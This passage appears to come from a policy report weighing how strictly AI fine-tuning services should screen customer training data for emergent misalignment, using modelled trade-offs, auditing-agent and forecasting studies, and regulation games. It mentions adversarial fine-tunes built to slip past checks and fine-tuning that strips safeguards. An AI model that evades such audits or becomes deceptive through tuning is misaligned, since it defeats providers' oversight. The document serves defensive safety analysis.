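Suppose that 30% of caught tunes reappear on open models (d = 0.3) and that a tune does 20% more harm there (r = 1.2). Both numbers are invented. Light checks catch 40% of the dangerous tunes they see and drive away 2% of customers early. They reduce harm by

0.02 × (−0.2) + 0.98 × 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.247

or about 25%. Strict checks catch 70%. If 25% of customers leave early, the reduction is −0.05 + 0.75 × 0.7 × 0.64 = 0.286, or 29%. If 40% leave early, it is only 19%, so the provider would have prevented more harm with light checks. The two policies are equal when about 31% leave early. Strict checks would do more harm than no checks only if 69% left early.

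The answer is sensitive to relative harm. The table keeps d at 0.3 and shows the reduction in harm for several values of r.

| Relative harm (r) | Light checks, 2% leave early | Strict checks, 10% leave early | Strict checks, 25% leave early | Strict checks, 40% leave early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34% | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| 1.0 | 27% | 44% | 37% | 29% |
| 1.2 | 25% | 38% | 29% | 19% |
| 2.0 | 14% | 15% | −4% | −23% |

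When r = 0.5, strict checks lower total risk by a wide margin, and customers who leave early have little effect on the result. When r = 2, strict checks raise total risk even if only a quarter of customers leave early.

These figures assume that the customers who leave early are a random sample of those with dangerous data. If everyone submitted, strict checks would catch 70 of every 100 dangerous tunes. Suppose the 25 whose customers leave early are all among those 70. The checks then catch 45, and the reduction falls from 29% to 24%, slightly less than light checks achieve. Customers can guess whether a violence filter will flag their file, but few could guess whether the file would cause emergent misalignment. Selective leaving is therefore probably a mild problem unless the provider publishes exactly what it looks for.

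### Which inputs have evidence

The catch rate has the best evidence. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent the training file, the original model and the fine-tuned model, and asked it to score the fine-tuned model's risk from 0 to 10. They ran 20 audits on each of eight deliberately harmful models and five harmless ones, all fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. The best version of the agent caught 56.2% of the harmful models with a false alarm rate of 1%.

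That 1% is one audit out of 100. With no false alarms allowed, the same version caught only 6.2% of the harmful fine-tunes, although another version with fewer tools caught 45.3%. The harmful fine-tunes were also attacks that the researchers chose because they got past existing checks, and only some involved emergent misalignment. On this evidence, a catch rate of 0.4 to 0.7 for customers' accidental mistakes is plausible but not established.

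The experiment is more useful as a warning about strict checks. Raising the allowed false alarm rate from 1% to 5% increased detection only from about 56% to 60.1%. Suppose 100 of 10,000 submitted fine-tuning jobs are dangerous. At a 1% false alarm rate, the provider catches 56 of them and wrongly blocks 99 harmless jobs. At 5%, it catches 60 and wrongly blocks 495, so catching four more dangerous jobs means blocking 396 more harmless ones. A higher chance of refusal makes customers more likely to leave without submitting a job.

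Relative harm (r) depends on how strongly the same file misaligns each model and how much damage each model does before someone stops it. If an open model is half as misaligned as the closed one but runs three times as long before anyone notices, r = 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. In experiments with insecure code, the ratio of open-model to closed-model misalignment ranged from about zero to well above 1, depending on the open model, but nobody has measured the difference in running time.

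Closed models may not resist bad data better, even if their makers spend more on safety. If anything, the evidence points the other way. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better alignment at the start lost more of it when tuned on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60), though they caution that this may reflect a general sensitivity to tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that changing a model's early training to make it better aligned gave no protection. All four models in that experiment became misaligned after tuning on each of three harmful files.

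A single number for r also leaves out differences in how models misbehave. Domingues and colleagues found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can behave very differently. An open model that flatters users and a closed one that deceives them might get the same score but would do different harm in a hospital.

The shares e and d are guesses, because no provider has published how many customers it loses before or after a refusal.

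### Later jobs and harmless tunes

The formula covers one job per customer, but a customer who leaves takes its later jobs elsewhere too. Suppose each of the 100 customers with dangerous data runs another dangerous job the next year. Under strict checks, 25 customers left early in the first round and about 16 more left after a refusal. With 41% of customers gone, strict checks reduce harm by 18% in the second round. Light checks have lost only 14% of customers and reduce harm by 19%. Strict checks prevent clearly more harm in the first round, but by the end of the third, light checks have prevented slightly more in total.

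This example is extreme, because few customers would submit dangerous data every time. But it shows why a provider should judge the effects of strict checks over several years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that small increases in marginal risk from open-weight model releases can add up over time.

Checks also drive away customers with harmless data, who are far more numerous. If customers can't tell whether their data is dangerous, the same share of both groups will leave early. If 100 of 10,000 customers have dangerous data, strict checks with e = 0.25 would drive away 2,475 customers with harmless data and reduce harm by the equivalent of 28.6 misaligned tunes. Light checks would drive away 198 and reduce harm by 24.7. Strict checks would therefore prevent the equivalent of 3.9 more misaligned tunes but drive away 2,277 more customers with harmless data. If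 losing oversight of a harmless tune adds even 0.2% of the harm of a misaligned one, the extra departures would cancel that benefit.

A harmless fine-tuned model can become dangerous when its owner puts it to a new use or finds a fault and never fixes it. Most harmless models will stay harmless, but the threshold is only 0.2%, and providers have no data showing that the share that become dangerous is below it.

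### Repairing a tune instead of refusing it

A provider can avoid much of this trade-off by changing how it trains the model. If it mixes safety examples into every job, it doesn't need to work out which files are dangerous, and it refuses nobody for a risk that it can remove. Let q be the share of harm that remains after the repair. The reduction is then

e(1 − r) + (1 − e)(1 − q)

With e = 0.02, r = 1.2 and q = 0.5, harm falls by 49%, compared with 29% from strict checks. Setting q = 0.5 assumes that half the harm remains, which is pessimistic because well-chosen safety data removed around nine-tenths of the misaligned answers in the Qwen experiments. However, closed models may respond less well.

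Customers would accept added safety data more readily if it didn't make their models worse at the intended task. Kaczér and colleagues tuned a model to answer questions in Faroese, a language in which it initially performed poorly. It answered 41.6% correctly after ordinary training and 40.3% with the chosen safety data mixed in. In a small test of reinforcement tuning on school mathematics, a model scored 90.7% with ordinary training and 91.3% with 5% safety data. Another method pushes the model's internal activity toward an "evil" persona during training so that the weights don't have to shift that way. With this method, the mathematics model scored 66% or lower, no better than before training.

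Repair does not remove narrow harm, so the provider would still have to refuse a file of dangerous medical advice or get the customer to correct it.

A provider could also offer an earlier checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein argue that an aligned model with 75% to 87% of the task skill is more useful than a fully trained misaligned one. That is true if those are the only choices, but a customer who can get the full skill from an open model, and doesn't see the misalignment, may choose that instead.

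### Predicting misalignment before training

An OpenAI customer can spend an hour training a model before learning that it has failed. In *Alignment Forecasting*, which OpenAI helped to fund, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such failures from the training file alone. Their forecaster estimates the probability that tuning a given model on a given file will make a particular type of misbehaviour, such as deception or sycophancy, clearly more common.

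The team tuned 17 models on a selection of 32 files, then asked each model 200 multiple-choice questions for each of 16 types of misbehaviour, asking each question 20 times. They counted an increase in misbehaviour only if it was statistically significant and larger than the change that harmless tuning usually causes in the same model. One file held financial answers that stated uncertain predictions as fact, which a real company could easily write without meaning any harm.

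The forecaster works in three steps:

1. An AI agent samples 100 to 200 of the file's 1,000 examples and reports any patterns that could corrupt a model.
2. A second reading scores how consistently the file pushes toward each type of misbehaviour. The highest of these scores serves as a measure of how broadly the file could corrupt the model.
3. A logistic regression combines the consistency score, the breadth score, how often that misbehaviour has appeared after other tunes, and how often the untuned model already shows it.

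Chen and colleagues tested the forecaster on five models and nine files that it had not seen. The models included GPT-4.1, which some OpenAI customers can still tune. Given one case in which misbehaviour increased and one in which it didn't, the forecaster ranked them correctly 80% of the time (an AUROC of 0.801). On a test set with equal numbers of each, it was right 69.7% of the time. Frontier models that read a sample of the file and guessed did about as well as chance, with GPT-5.6 Sol scoring 48.8% and Claude Fable 5 scoring 51.0%.

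An accuracy of 70% is too low to justify refusing customers. Suppose the forecaster catches 70% of dangerous files and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 files, 100 of them dangerous, it would flag 70 dangerous files and 2,970 harmless ones. A provider could still use it to decide which fine-tuned models to test thoroughly. The provider would then thoroughly test 3,040 models instead of 10,000 and could test the rest more lightly, but the rest would include 30 dangerous models.

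The forecaster might also help customers fix their data. Chen and colleagues used its scores to remove suspicious examples from 1,000 ordinary chat conversations that had already passed OpenAI's filter. On the multiple-choice questions, this added the least misalignment of the four approaches they compared, though it tied for least on one of the four models. In longer, open-ended audits of GPT-4.1, the benefit was within the margin of error. If the method improves, customers could get a list of suspicious examples before training starts. Microsoft and OpenAI often don't provide such a list even after a refusal.

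In their analysis, differences between files explained more of the variation in outcomes than differences between models did. This suggests that a dangerous file will often be dangerous on both the hosted model and the open-weight model a customer moves to, which would bring the misalignment part of relative harm, r, closer to 1. The insecure-code experiments found much larger differences between models, so the pattern may depend on the kind of file. All the evidence comes from supervised tuning on 1,000 examples, and the team hasn't tested the forecaster on files disguised to fool it.

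### Stricter checks only where the stakes are high

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends that developers base how openly they release a model on its assessed risk. A tuning service could likewise base how strictly it checks each customer on the risk of the model being tuned. The helpline firm's classifier, which returns only labels, needs less scrutiny than a medical assistant.

Suppose a fifth of the dangerous tunes are for high-stakes uses and account for 80% of the potential harm. The provider applies the strict checks to them, with 25% leaving early, and the light checks to everyone else. The total reduction is 0.8 × 0.286 + 0.2 × 0.247 = 0.278, or 28%, compared with 29% under strict checks for everyone. But the share of all customers with dangerous tunes who leave early is 6.6% instead of 25%, and most harmless customers avoid the strict checks.

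The weakness is that customers may misdescribe their plans or change them later. A closed provider can limit this because it runs the model. It could approve the helpline firm's fine-tuned model only for returning labels, and require a stricter test before allowing it to chat.

### Similar checks at managed services

Managed services that tune open models could close the easiest way around a closed provider's checks by running checks of their own. Suppose two-thirds of the customers who turn to open models use a managed service, and the rest run the training themselves. If managed services also catch 70% of dangerous tunes, and 30% of the customers they refuse move to self-run tuning, the strict checks with 25% early leavers reduce harm by 45% instead of 29%. Fewer customers would leave early, since switching to a managed service would no longer let them avoid checks.

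Each service has a commercial reason to stay laxer than its rivals, so getting them all to adopt similar checks would probably take an industry agreement or a law. Even then, customers could still tune open-weight models themselves. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests addressing this through the hardware, by recording training runs and limiting the computing power available to unrecorded ones. This could work for large runs, but the helpline firm's job costs about $4, and a limit low enough to affect it would interfere with a great deal of ordinary computing.

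The same paper points out that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards of closed models as well as open ones, so restricting open weights alone does not solve the problem. This supports checks on services that fine-tune either kind of model.

### How a weak rule can make a model less safe

Rules can also change how much effort companies put into safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a game between a creator, which builds a general model, and an adapter, which tunes it for a particular use. A regulator first sets minimum safety levels. The two companies then agree on how to share revenue, the creator brings the model to safety level g, and the adapter raises it to a final level s. Safer products earn more, but each further improvement costs more than the last.

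With the cost and revenue constants all set to 1 and revenue split equally, the profits are

- Creator: s/2 − g²
- Adapter: s/2 − (s − g)²

Without rules, the adapter does best by adding 0.25 to whatever the creator provides. The creator's best choice is g = 0.25, so the product ends up at 0.5.

Now the regulator requires a final safety level of 0.49 from the adapter alone, which is lower than the level the product already had. The creator can now invest nothing in safety and leave all of it to the adapter. The adapter still makes a tiny profit by complying, so it raises safety to exactly 0.49 and no further.

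| Minimum safety levels | Creator's level (g) | Final level (s) | Creator's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Adapter 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Creator 0.5, adapter 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Laufer and colleagues prove that in games of this form, some weak rule on the adapter alone will lower the final safety level, however the two companies split the revenue, as long as both get a share. In this example, the safety level falls only slightly, but the adapter loses nearly all its profit.

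Binding rules on both companies can double the safety level and leave both better off. The companies couldn't reach this result with a simple promise, because once the creator had invested 0.5, the adapter would earn more by stopping at 0.75 than by going on to 1.0. The creator would then make a profit of only 0.125, less than it makes without any rules, so it wouldn't invest 0.5 in the first place.

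Whether stricter rules backfire depends on how the game models the market. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models several adapters that compete with each other and bargain with one provider over fees. The model assumes that more safety training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. Minimum safety levels for either the provider or the adapters increase investment in safety, and Tsoy does not find the backfiring effect. But strict rules reduce profits and could lead the provider to leave the market. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) finds a different problem with penalties for keeping models closed. The developer may pay the penalty and stay closed, which leaves both companies in the game worse off and the model no more open.

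### How far the game applies to private checks

A provider's own checks resemble the rule that applies only to adapters, because they constrain the customer but not the provider. A provider that can refuse any bad fine-tune has less reason to spend money on safer training methods. OpenAI and Microsoft already leave customers to do most of the work of finding and fixing faults in their own files. That fits the game's prediction, but a company that hadn't developed a better method would do the same.

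In the game, both companies earn nothing if either withdraws, but a real customer could tune an open model instead. If the adapter could earn 0.1 elsewhere, the creator would have to invest about 0.11 to keep it, rather than nothing, though the product would still end up at 0.49. If the adapter could earn 0.188 elsewhere, as much as it earns without rules, the creator would invest 0.25 again and the weak rule would no longer backfire. Good open models may therefore deter a closed provider from pushing too much of the safety work onto its customers, even though they also give those customers a way around the checks.

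A more serious mismatch is that the adapter in the game can't make the model less safe, whereas tuning does in cases of emergent misalignment. If early safety training gives as little protection as *Alignment Pretraining* found, extra spending on the base model might not protect it when a customer tunes it on a bad file. The provider would have to improve the tuning process instead, for example by adding safety data and using better tests.

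The idea of binding both companies applies better here. A customer has reason to accept strict checks if the provider accepts obligations in return, such as a deadline for each decision, a limit on false blocks and an attempt at repair before any refusal. These obligations would need to be in the customer's contract, because a provider can change its own policy at any time. An outside auditor could check the rate of false blocks, which a single customer cannot see.
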